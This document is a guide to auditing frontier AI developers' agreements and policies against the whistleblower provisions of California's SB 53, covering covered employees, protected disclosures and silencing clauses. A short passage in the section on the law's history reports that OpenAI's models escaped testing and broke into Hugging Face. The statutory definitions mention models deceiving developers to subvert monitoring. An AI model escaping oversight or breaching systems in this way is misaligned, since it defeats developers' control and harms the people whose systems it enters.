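# Auditing frontier AI developers' agreements against California's SB 53 whistleblower provisions

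## What SB 53 requires and whom it binds

California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that build such models must publish information about how they manage the gravest risks, and they may not silence or punish certain employees who warn about those risks. The protection for employees applies to employment contracts, confidentiality agreements, severance agreements and codes of conduct. A clause that forbids staff to discuss a model with outsiders might be unremarkable at most companies but still breach SB 53 at a company the law covers.

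### The two parts of the law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two parts that concern an auditor. One is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), which sits in the Business and Professions Code. The other is a short chapter of the Labor Code on whistleblowers, sections 1107 to 1107.2. Section 1107.1 holds the duties that a review of agreements has to test. (The bill also plans a public computing cluster, which has no bearing here.)

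The TFAIA is mostly about disclosure. The biggest developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Every developer the law covers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. No covered developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. An auditor of employment agreements needs to know these duties because employees may report a breach of any of them.

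### Which companies the law covers

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to, so the law can apply to a company months before it has a finished product. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it.

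It is hard to tell which companies meet these definitions, because SB 53 creates no public register of covered developers and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power went into a model. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

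That list is now too short. In 2025 Anthropic described itself to legislators as one of the frontier developers the bill would govern, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as other frontier labs. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on new California bills, treats OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the frontier labs that state regulation would bind. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold because the test includes affiliates. A sensible working list of large frontier developers for December 2026 is therefore OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta and Microsoft easily exceed the revenue threshold, so their status depends only on whether they meet the computing-power threshold.

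This is an inference from public facts, and an auditor should not rest a finding on it. The auditor should instead ask the company for a signed statement of its training compute and group revenue, and keep it on file. Whether a company is covered can also change from year to year. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the developer definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would cut the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure.

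### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it engages, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

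The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. LawAI points out that the closed list also leaves out cyberattacks directed by a human, however large, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents.

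The Labor Code chapter defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death, bodily injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

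Of the listed events, only the deception event can occur before anyone is harmed. The list also helps determine whom the law protects, because section 1107.1 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. The scope of that phrase is disputed.

The TFAIA's versions of both definitions are slightly narrower. They cover frontier models, while the Labor Code chapter covers foundation models, which have no compute threshold. So once a company is a frontier developer, a danger from one of its smaller models can still support a protected report. Stolen weights that cause only financial loss are a critical safety incident under the Labor Code but not under the TFAIA. A company's safety framework will normally follow the TFAIA wording. If the legal department copies those definitions into a whistleblower policy, the policy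 will describe fewer protected reports than the statute does, and a reviewer who knows only one set of definitions will miss the discrepancy.

### The duties in section 1107.1

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a free online copy of the code, reproduces the text in force. Four subdivisions of § 1107.1 impose duties that show up in company documents.

| Subdivision | What the developer must or must not do | Who is bound |
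|---|---|---|
| (a) Silencing rules | Must not stop a covered employee from telling the listed recipients about a catastrophic danger or a TFAIA violation, whether by rule, regulation, policy or contract (making, adopting, enforcing or entering into one all count), and must not retaliate against an employee who tells them | All frontier developers |
| (b) Contracts that block section 1102.5 reports | Must not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure that California's general whistleblower law protects | All frontier developers |
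| (d) Notice | Must give all covered employees clear notice of their rights and responsibilities, for example through a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written one that each of them acknowledges | All frontier developers |
| (e) Anonymous process | Must run a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly sharing with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses | Large frontier developers only |

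Subdivision (a) covers disclosures to the California Attorney General, any federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the TFAIA.

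If SB 53 strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal government body, the contract prevails, but only to the extent of the conflict. If a company defends a restrictive clause on that ground, the auditor needs to see the federal contract and confirm that the conflict exists.

### Section 1102.5, the older baseline

California already had a whistleblower law covering every industry, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It bars employers from making, adopting or enforcing any rule, regulation or policy that stops employees from reporting a suspected breach of law, and from retaliating against employees who report one. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a breach occurred, and may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The section protects employees in any job, but it does not protect contractors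 or cover dangers that involve no breach of law.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued against the new law, telling legislators that existing protections already covered AI and that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" were too subjective to give employers a clear line. But the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group that Newsom had convened, observed in its report that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy, and so create a real risk, without breaking any law. Section 1102.5 would not have protected an employee who reported such a release.

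SB 53 closes this gap in two ways. First, covered employees can now report a catastrophic danger even if nothing illegal has happened. Second, the TFAIA makes much previously legal conduct illegal. A large frontier developer that departs from its own published framework now violates state law, so any of its employees, covered or not, can report the departure under section 1102.5, a right that section 1107.1 expressly preserves. At the largest companies, the working group's example is therefore now an ordinary report of a legal violation. The protection for reports of lawful dangers matters most at frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which don't need a framework, and for hazards that a framework does not address.

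A smaller change of wording may matter more to an auditor reading agreements. Section 1102.5 refers to rules, regulations and policies. Section 1107.1 adds contracts, and adds "enter into" to the list of forbidden acts. A confidentiality agreement that an employee signed individually is plainly a contract, but a lawyer could argue about whether it is a "policy". SB 53 settles that argument for covered employees, while only the older wording applies to everyone else.

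### How the law took its present form

SB 53 is State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI developers. The legislature passed his first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model and to hire outside auditors, and it would have allowed employees to report noncompliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then commissioned a working group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

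SB 53 was by then already before the legislature as a much smaller bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, describes a version that covered only whistleblowers and the public computing cluster. That version protected every employee of a developer and set a higher casualty threshold, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Its ban covered rules, regulations and policies but did not mention contracts. Senator Scott Wiener announced the bill's expansion into a transparency law on 9 July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

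The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the last round of amendments, printed in early September, about a week before the final committee hearing. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and only large developers have to run an anonymous process. They also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and protection for contractors. As a result, the committee notes, outside red-teamers (people who probe a model for weaknesses) and auditors have no protection under the whistleblower provisions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' complaints that the late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Judging by the text alone, that description is fair. Between April and September, the bill came to cover fewer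 people, although it also came to cover more subjects and more kinds of document.

California politics have since shifted toward stronger AI regulation. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, wanted a stronger version after its models escaped testing and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors who assess AI systems for compliance with state law. In November, the governor's office published proposals for mandatory independent oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

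### From statute to audit criteria

An audit criterion is a requirement that an auditor checks evidence against. Audit evidence is verifiable information, such as a signed agreement, a log showing who received a notice, or an interview answer that a second person can confirm. The auditor finds that the company meets the criterion, that it does not, or that the evidence is insufficient to decide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, an analysis of a 2026 bill on AI verification, separates checks for minimum legal compliance from assessments of whether a system goes beyond it. A review against section 1107.1 is the first kind, because it checks only whether the company meets the legal minimum.

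Auditors cannot use the section as a criterion as written, because its drafters wrote it for courts. A judge applies subdivision (a) after a dispute has arisen over a specific employee, report and dismissal, and can hear witnesses on what the contract meant and what the company did. An auditor usually has only contract templates and no dispute, and must decide in advance whether a clause would stop someone from speaking.

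The auditor has to break subdivision (a) into testable statements. The subdivision names four forbidden acts, four kinds of instrument, four kinds of recipient and two subjects of disclosure. Each statement picks one item from each category and names the documents to examine. One such statement is "No confidentiality agreement that the company has entered into with a covered employee prevents that employee from telling the Attorney General about a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk." Two competent people reading the same agreements should usually reach the same answer. Four recipients and two subjects make eight such statements for each type of agreement, and a clause can easily pass some and fail others. For example, a confidentiality agreement with an exception for "reports of unlawful conduct to government agencies" covers TFAIA violations but not dangers that break no law.

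Some of the statute's terms, such as "clear" notice and a "reasonable" process, require judgement. So does "prevents", because a clause can deter people without forbidding anything. For each of these terms, the auditor should record the reading used and the reason for it, so that a reviewer can disagree with the reading without redoing the work. SB 53 directs that its provisions "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours the more protective of two plausible readings.

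Retaliation is something a company does to a particular person, so a template agreement will rarely reveal it. A review of only agreements and policies can establish that a developer has breached subdivision (a), but finding no breach does not show how the company treats people who report.

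## Working out which employees and disclosures are covered

Section 1107.1 protects only covered employees, so the same confidentiality clause can breach it in one employee's agreement and be lawful in a colleague's. Before reviewing any agreement, an auditor therefore has to determine which employees are covered, what the law lets them disclose, and to whom. Determining who is covered requires a register, a dated list of the people the company treats as covered. SB 53 does not explicitly require a register, but every frontier developer must give notice to all its covered employees, and it cannot show that it has done so without a list of them.

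Larkmoor AI, an invented large frontier developer, has 2,400 employees and lists 310 of them in its register of covered employees. The right number is 90, 310 or 700, depending on how one reads the definition of "covered employee."

### The definition word by word

Section 1107 of the Labor Code, as published by the legal database FindLaw, defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Almost every word of this definition affects how many employees are covered.

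"Employee" leaves out independent contractors, and also board members who hold no job at the company.

"Responsible for" might mean that the company has assigned the work to the person, or only that their work affects the outcome. The bill's history supports the first reading. The March 2025 draft, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), protected contractors and unpaid advisers "involved with" assessing, managing or addressing risk, and ordinary employees regardless of their work. The enacted text applies a similar standard to everyone but uses the narrower phrase "responsible for". An engineer who once answered an evaluator's questions was involved in the assessment but not responsible for it. But the definition contains no word such as "primarily" or "senior", so a junior analyst qualifies by running a single recurring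 safety test.

The verbs are joined by "or", so any one of them is enough. "Assessing" applies to people who measure danger, for instance through evaluations or red-teaming. "Managing" applies to those who set thresholds and approve releases. "Addressing" is the broadest and includes anyone who builds safeguards, protects model weights or responds to incidents.

The words "risk of" mean that an employee whose job is to prevent an incident qualifies from the first day of work, even if the company never has one.

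The Labor Code's wider definition matters most in practice for "critical safety incidents". The TFAIA wording leaves out thefts of weights that cause only financial loss, so a company using it could argue that its security engineers guard a commercial asset, and that deaths are too remote to be part of their job. That argument fails under the Labor Code, because preventing loss of property is part of a security engineer's job. Staff who protect a developer's smaller models are also covered.

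How far this reaches depends on what "property" means. The TFAIA defines it as tangible or intangible property, but the Labor Code chapter neither defines the word nor adopts that definition. If a thief's copying of the weights is itself a loss of property, nearly every theft of weights is a critical safety incident, but far fewer thefts qualify if only later damage counts, such as thieves using the stolen model to wreck a hospital network. Engineers who guard the weights belong on the register either way, but it is unclear whether people less directly involved, such as those who look after laptops and office networks, do too.

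### Three readings and three headcounts

According to LawAI, the definition of a covered employee could be read narrowly, to include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk, or broadly, to include any employee with any responsibility for information security, and so a substantial share of the workforce. A reading based on assigned tasks falls between the two.

| Reading | Test | Who qualifies at Larkmoor | Total |
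|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Catastrophic risk is the employee's main job | Safety researchers and evaluators | 90 |
| Middle | The company has given the employee a task in assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a listed incident | The 90, plus 130 security engineers who protect weights and monitoring systems, 50 incident responders and safeguard engineers, and 40 managers, lawyers and executives who approve releases or supervise this work | 310 |
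| Broad | The employee's ordinary work affects that risk, whether or not the company has assigned it | The 310, plus 390 general IT and security staff and engineers who train models or can reach the weights | 700 |

The narrow reading fits the text poorly. It makes "addressing" almost redundant, and it doesn't account for weight thefts, which can be critical safety incidents even if no catastrophe occurs.

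The liberal-construction clause supports the broad reading, but the bill's history weighs against it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis describes a version that still protected every employee, and the September amendments narrowed this to covered employees. A court might be reluctant to read "responsible for" so loosely that the narrowing has little effect. That objection is not decisive, though, because even the broad reading excludes 1,700 of Larkmoor's 2,400 people.

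The Senate's final floor analysis gives the broad reading a little more support. It describes whistleblowers as often "the last line of defense" and refers to employees with direct knowledge of risks, without limiting them to a safety team. But parts of the analysis describe an earlier draft, so it is weak evidence of what the final wording means.

The middle reading is the best basis for a finding because it follows the word "responsible" and the auditor can test it against documents. LawAI is somewhat more generous and thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are likely to be covered. To allow for this, the auditor can record a failure if one of the 310 is missing from the register, and a legal risk if one of the other 390 is missing, naming the reading on which that risk depends.

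For many documents, the choice of reading makes no difference. If all 2,400 employees sign the same confidentiality agreement, at least 90 covered employees have signed it on any reading, and a clause that silences them is a breach. The headcount matters for the duty to give notice, for access to the anonymous channel, and for agreements that only some teams sign. A developer can avoid most of the argument by giving everyone the same notice and the same terms, since notifying extra people does almost no harm and missing a covered employee breaks the law.

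### Evidence for the register

The published safety framework is the natural place to start at a large developer. Under SB 53, it must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether to release a model, secures unreleased weights, identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The auditor lists these functions, asks which team performs each one, and checks that the team is on the register. A developer may redact the published version but must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the auditor should ask for the full text.

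A framework on its own will produce too short a list, because it follows the narrower TFAIA definitions and need not mention smaller models. Other records fill the gap:

- job descriptions and yearly objectives, which show what the company expected of a person;
- incident rosters and on-call schedules, which show who must respond if weights leak or a model escapes its controls;
- sign-off records for risk assessments and releases;
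- lists of people who administer access to the weights;
- drafting records for the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Job descriptions are the weakest of these. They go out of date, and a generic title such as "member of technical staff" doesn't show what someone is responsible for. If a job description and a roster disagree, the roster is better evidence because it records what the company relied on the person to do. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold may have no framework to start from, but the auditor can still ask who would prepare an incident report.

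Auditors have to check the register in both directions. If they start from the register and look for supporting records, they will find people who should not be on it, which is rarely a legal problem. If they start from the rosters and sign-offs and look for those names on the register, they will find people the company left out. Larkmoor's total of 310 matches the middle reading exactly, but that is weak evidence that the register lists the right people. A register could list 20 safety researchers who left last spring, omit 20 engineers who joined the on-call rota in the summer, and still total 310.

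### Hard cases

The final amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from the bill, but Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a good lawyer could argue that the law still covers some of them. LawAI thinks this argument is strongest for people who work full-time for one company on long contracts. Calling someone a contractor in an agreement does not determine whether they are legally an employee. Section 2775 of the Labor Code presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee unless the hiring company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and independently runs a business doing the same kind of work. Many occupations have exceptions, but it is hard to argue that a red-teamer who has spent two years testing models full-time for an AI developer works outside the developer's usual business. The auditor should list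 such people separately and ask a lawyer whether they are covered.

Workers from staffing agencies are better protected under the older law, section 1102.5. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), that section also treats certain businesses that take workers from a labour contractor as employers. An agency worker at Larkmoor who reports a breach of the TFAIA may therefore have protection against Larkmoor as well as the agency. Section 1107.1 has no such provision for dangers that break no law.

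**Outside evaluators.** The July 2025 draft would have barred developers from silencing organisations that help them assess catastrophic risk, and those organisations' employees. The final law omits this protection, and Ganz and Koch point out that a non-disclosure agreement can prohibit an evaluator from taking concerns to the developer's board, a regulator or the public. Section 1102.5 still protects an evaluator's employee against their own employer, because the reported breach need not be the employer's own. However, that section gives the evaluation firm no defence if the developer sues or cancels the contract. A restrictive evaluator agreement is therefore worth mentioning in an audit report, but it does not breach section 1107.1.

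**Former employees.** SB 53 has no rule on people who have left. A severance agreement signed while someone is still employed is a contract with a covered employee, so the ban naturally applies to a clause in it that blocks later reports. It is less clear whether the ban applies to an agreement signed after the last day, or to a threat to enforce an old agreement against someone who left a year ago. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in May 2025, would expressly cover former employees. It is sensible to read SB 53 as protecting them too, because the law's purpose would fail if a developer could silence people by waiting until they leave. An auditor who adopts that reading should record it as an interpretation.

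Someone who moves from the safety team to a product team raises a similar problem, because they may know about a danger but no longer be responsible for it. The register should keep listing former members of covered teams, with the date each one moved, at least while they remain employed.

**Staff outside California.** According to LawAI, the Labor Code governs only employees whose employment contracts are under California law. The auditor needs to know both which law the contract selects and where the employee actually works. Someone who lives and works in San Francisco may still be covered if their contract selects Delaware law, because section 925 of the Labor Code generally lets such an employee void a term that takes away California's protection. An engineer in London on an English contract is probably not covered by SB 53, even if they do the same job as a covered colleague in California.

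The definition does not exclude managers. A state notice in CSUDH's *whistleblower protection act* quotes the general whistleblower law's definition of "employee" as any person employed by an employer, public or private. A head of security or a chief scientist can therefore be both a covered employee and a person to whom others report. Companies sometimes leave executives off lists of covered employees, assuming that whistleblower rules exist for junior staff, so an auditor should check for that omission.

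### What the employee must believe

An employee does not have to be right. Section 1107.1 requires "reasonable cause to believe", which LawAI regards as a standard favourable to whistleblowers and in line with existing California law. In practice the employee needs facts that could lead a sensible person in the same position to the same conclusion. A rumour is not enough, but proof is not necessary. (The anonymous internal channel has a lower standard, good faith.)

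For reports about danger, the belief must be that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not define the phrase, but other whistleblower laws use similar wording. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommended as a model in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois has a similar rule for private employers. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. California courts need not follow that decision, but auditors can use its factors as a checklist.

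Suppose a Larkmoor evaluator finds that a model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen more transmissible, and that the filter that blocks such answers has been off for one customer since Tuesday. The danger is specific because the evaluator has identified a mechanism, and substantial because the harm could be enormous and begin at once. A general complaint that Larkmoor releases models too quickly may be true, but it doesn't identify a specific or substantial danger.

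SB 53 requires more than its federal relative because of the final words, "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The employee's belief has to cover every element of that definition, including the scale of the harm. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove the scale of the damage. But she is right that the standard is difficult to meet, because an employee who is sure that a model is dangerous may still have no sound basis for estimating how many people it would hurt.

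### Who may tell what to whom

The matrix below combines section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, with section 1102.5. Every entry is for an employee who has reasonable cause. "Danger" means a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of law, and "Yes" means that at least one of the two sections protects the disclosure.

| Recipient | Covered employee: danger | Covered employee: TFAIA breach | Other employee: danger | Other employee: TFAIA breach |
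|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Federal authority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if a government or law enforcement agency |
| Manager with authority over the employee | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Colleague with power to investigate or correct | Only if the colleague is also covered | Yes | No | Yes |
| Office of Emergency Services | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legislators | Doubtful for Congress; otherwise no | Yes, as evidence to an investigation, hearing or inquiry; otherwise doubtful | No | Yes, as evidence to an investigation, hearing or inquiry; otherwise doubtful |
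| Press or public | No | No | No | No |

Employees may still have legal protection when SB 53 does not cover them or their disclosure. The business groups that opposed the bill pointed out, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, that section 6310 of the Labor Code already protects reports of unsafe working conditions. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that California courts let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Neither protection gives employees a clear right to report a dangerous model.

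Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. It must mean California's, because the TFAIA requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature each year on what covered employees have disclosed. The distinction makes little practical difference, since the US Attorney General is a federal authority and so is a protected recipient anyway.

Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly committee's summary of existing law, officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review, so LawAI's criticism that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement is incorrect for the hotline. The caller's report is also exempt from public-records requests. The Attorney General may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government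 or a suitable state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security.

It is less clear whether SB 53 covers disclosures to Congress. Both LawAI and Luskin doubt that a member of Congress is a "federal authority". Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, SB 53 does not list members of Congress as recipients. Section 1102.5 protects testimony about suspected breaches of law before any public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry, but protection for a private email to a senator's office is much less certain.

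The Office of Emergency Services is the recipient employees are most likely to misjudge. Section 1107.1 does not list it, even though it must provide a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. A covered employee who tells the Office about a danger that breaks no law is not protected under section 1107.1 or section 1102.5, but would be protected if they told the Attorney General. A company's failure to report an incident on time is itself a TFAIA breach, so any employee may report it to the Office under section 1102.5.

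Reports made inside the company can also fall outside the statute. If a danger breaks no law, reporting it to a colleague is protected only if that colleague has authority over the person reporting or is a covered employee with power to investigate. If Larkmoor's policy sends safety concerns to an employment lawyer who is not on the register, an engineer who follows the policy may not be protected. The auditor should check that everyone who receives or investigates such reports is on the register.

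Coverage can matter even for a breach that every employee has a right to report, because the two sections also differ in ways the matrix cannot show. Section 1102.5 does not apply to employers' measures to protect trade secrets, while section 1107.1 has no such exception. A covered Larkmoor employee who sends the Attorney General a confidential test result showing that the company ignored its own framework can rely on section 1107.1. A colleague who is not covered and sends the same result may face an argument that section 1102.5 does not apply because the document contains a trade secret.

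The older section, 1102.5, is stronger in another respect. It protects a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", and section 1107.1 lacks those words. Because covered employees are by definition people whose jobs involve dealing with risk, an employer might argue that a safety researcher's worrying memo was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. The liberal-construction clause is a good answer to that argument, which would defeat the purpose of the law. Section 1102.5 also protects an employee from retaliation over a family member's report, which partly answers LawAI's complaint that SB 53 leaves relatives exposed.

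### The dispute over the law's scope

Critics object most to the threshold. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and calls the figure unprecedented, since New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The threshold should seldom prevent reports about a model that helps build biological weapons, because such a model threatens far more than 50 people if it threatens anyone. It is a more serious obstacle to reporting crimes that a model commits on its own, such as a fraud that costs victims $300 million.

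The final "single incident" rule is narrower than the drafts. In July 2025 the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have included a model that kills people in separate events over several months. It also counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, which would have included attacks directed by a human. The final text dropped the broader wording in both places, although it also lowered the casualty threshold. Luskin also objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada as lawful but deadly.

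SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger, even if no one has been hurt yet, contrary to a common criticism. The San Francisco Public Press published a table in which the law gives no protection before harm occurs, and contrasted it with laws for aviation, cars and railways. The table is based on reading the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, as a list of what employees may report. That list only helps to identify who is covered. Senator Wiener told the newspaper that protection would apply "before or after" harm, and the law's text supports him.

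One real gap in SB 53 is that, as LawAI notes, it does not expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, complains in its *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* that the governor's working group never discussed protecting public disclosure, although EU law does so when other channels fail.

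Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrow law by telling the San Francisco Public Press that more people might use the protections unfairly if too many had access to them, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. LawAI accepts that people who work on critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. The working group also warned that covering contractors might force developers to set up extra reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative replies that most of these companies already run such channels in Europe.

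The trade-secret argument is the weakest, because SB 53 already deals with leaks by limiting who may receive a report. Letting more employees report to the Attorney General would not make secrets public. The concern about the number of reports is stronger. California's Department of Justice told legislators that it would need eight new staff, at about $2 million a year, for its work under the bill, though that estimate was for a version in which it also handled incident reports. The requirement of a specific and substantial danger already screens out vague warnings, whoever sends them, but hundreds of those could otherwise overwhelm a small office.

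The narrow scope may also affect what companies write in their safety frameworks. Bullock and Arnold warned the working group that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees, who can report a danger whatever the framework contains. On the middle reading, Larkmoor's other 2,090 employees can report a lawful danger mainly when it also breaches the framework. More precise promises would let these employees report more, which gives Larkmoor a reason to keep its promises vague.

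## Testing agreements and policies against the bar on silencing rules

Once the auditor has a register of covered employees, the next step is to read the agreements those people have signed and the rules they work under. Subdivision (a) of section 1107.1 bans silencing them. A developer breaches it when one of four listed acts, done with one of four kinds of instrument, has one of two listed effects on a protected report. "Protected report" here means a covered employee's disclosure to one of the four listed recipients about a catastrophic danger or a TFAIA violation.

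### The elements of subdivision (a)

| Element | What counts | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Writing or revising an instrument | Nothing the developer has written or revised since 1 January 2026 blocks or punishes a protected report |
| Adopt | Taking over someone else's text, such as a parent company's code of conduct | No outside text that the developer has applied to its staff since that date blocks or punishes a protected report |
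| Enforce | Acting on an instrument through a warning letter, lawsuit, disciplinary step or withheld payment | Since that date, the developer has taken no such step under an instrument that blocks or punishes a protected report |
| Enter into | Signing, renewing or amending a contract | No contract the developer has signed, renewed or amended since that date blocks or punishes a protected report |
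| Rule | Any instruction that staff must follow, written or spoken | Nobody in authority has told covered employees to avoid protected reports or to ask permission first |
| Regulation | A detailed internal procedure, such as an information-security standard | No procedure for handling information stands in the way of a protected report |
| Policy | A standing document, such as a code of conduct or media policy | Every policy on confidentiality or outside contact leaves protected reports open |
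| Contract | Any binding agreement, including share agreements | Every contract that limits what covered employees may disclose leaves protected reports open |
| Prevents | Forbidding a report or making it depend on a condition | A covered employee can make each of the eight kinds of report (four recipients, two subjects) without breaching the instrument |
| Retaliates | Attaching a penalty to a report | No instrument takes away pay, shares or anything else because of a protected report |

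A bad clause will normally fail three of these criteria, one each for the act, the instrument and the effect. The auditor should report these as a single failure.

The ban applies equally to rules, regulations and policies, so it rarely matters which one a document is. Spoken rules and security procedures deserve particular attention because reviewers tend to go straight to the contracts. If Larkmoor's head of security tells the incident team to clear any contact with regulators with the legal department, that instruction is a rule, even though no contract template will contain it. A "need to know" procedure can also violate the ban if it stops an engineer on one project from reporting a dangerous test result internally, to a covered colleague who has authority to investigate it.

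A contract can breach subdivision (a) even if the employee is not a party to it. Suppose Larkmoor promises a customer that its staff will not discuss the customer's incidents with anyone outside the two companies. If Larkmoor's engineers have to honour that promise, it stops them from reporting those incidents to the Attorney General as effectively as a clause in their own agreements would.

In the text of subdivision (a) that Counsel Stack reproduces, "retaliates" is parallel to "prevents", so its grammatical subject is the rule or contract, not the developer. A clause that cancels an employee's shares for speaking to the Attorney General therefore breaches the subdivision on the day the developer signs it, even if nobody ever loses a share. Retaliation by conduct, such as a dismissal, must also be covered, because later subdivisions set the burden of proof and provide for injunctions for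 employees who suffer it.

Subdivision (a) binds only the frontier developer, while section 1102.5 also binds "any person acting on behalf of the employer" (Counsel Stack, *California § 1102.5*). The difference matters for shares, which companies often issue through a separate entity. If that entity signs a silencing clause, the auditor should look for the developer's own part in it, such as an exit letter that relies on the clause.

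### What subdivision (b) adds

Subdivision (b) forbids only entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure that section 1102.5 protects. It does not ban enforcing such a contract, and it does not mention retaliation. But it covers far more reports than subdivision (a), because section 1102.5 is not limited to the TFAIA or to that subdivision's four recipients. The criterion is: "No contract that the developer has entered into since 1 January 2026 prevents a covered employee from reporting a suspected breach of any law to any recipient listed in section 1102.5."

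Suppose Larkmoor's confidentiality agreement forbids all outside disclosure except reports to the Attorney General and federal authorities. An engineer believes Larkmoor has hidden a critical safety incident and wants to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The agreement complies with subdivision (a), because that subdivision does not list the office, but violates subdivision (b), because hiding the incident breaks state law and the office is a government agency.
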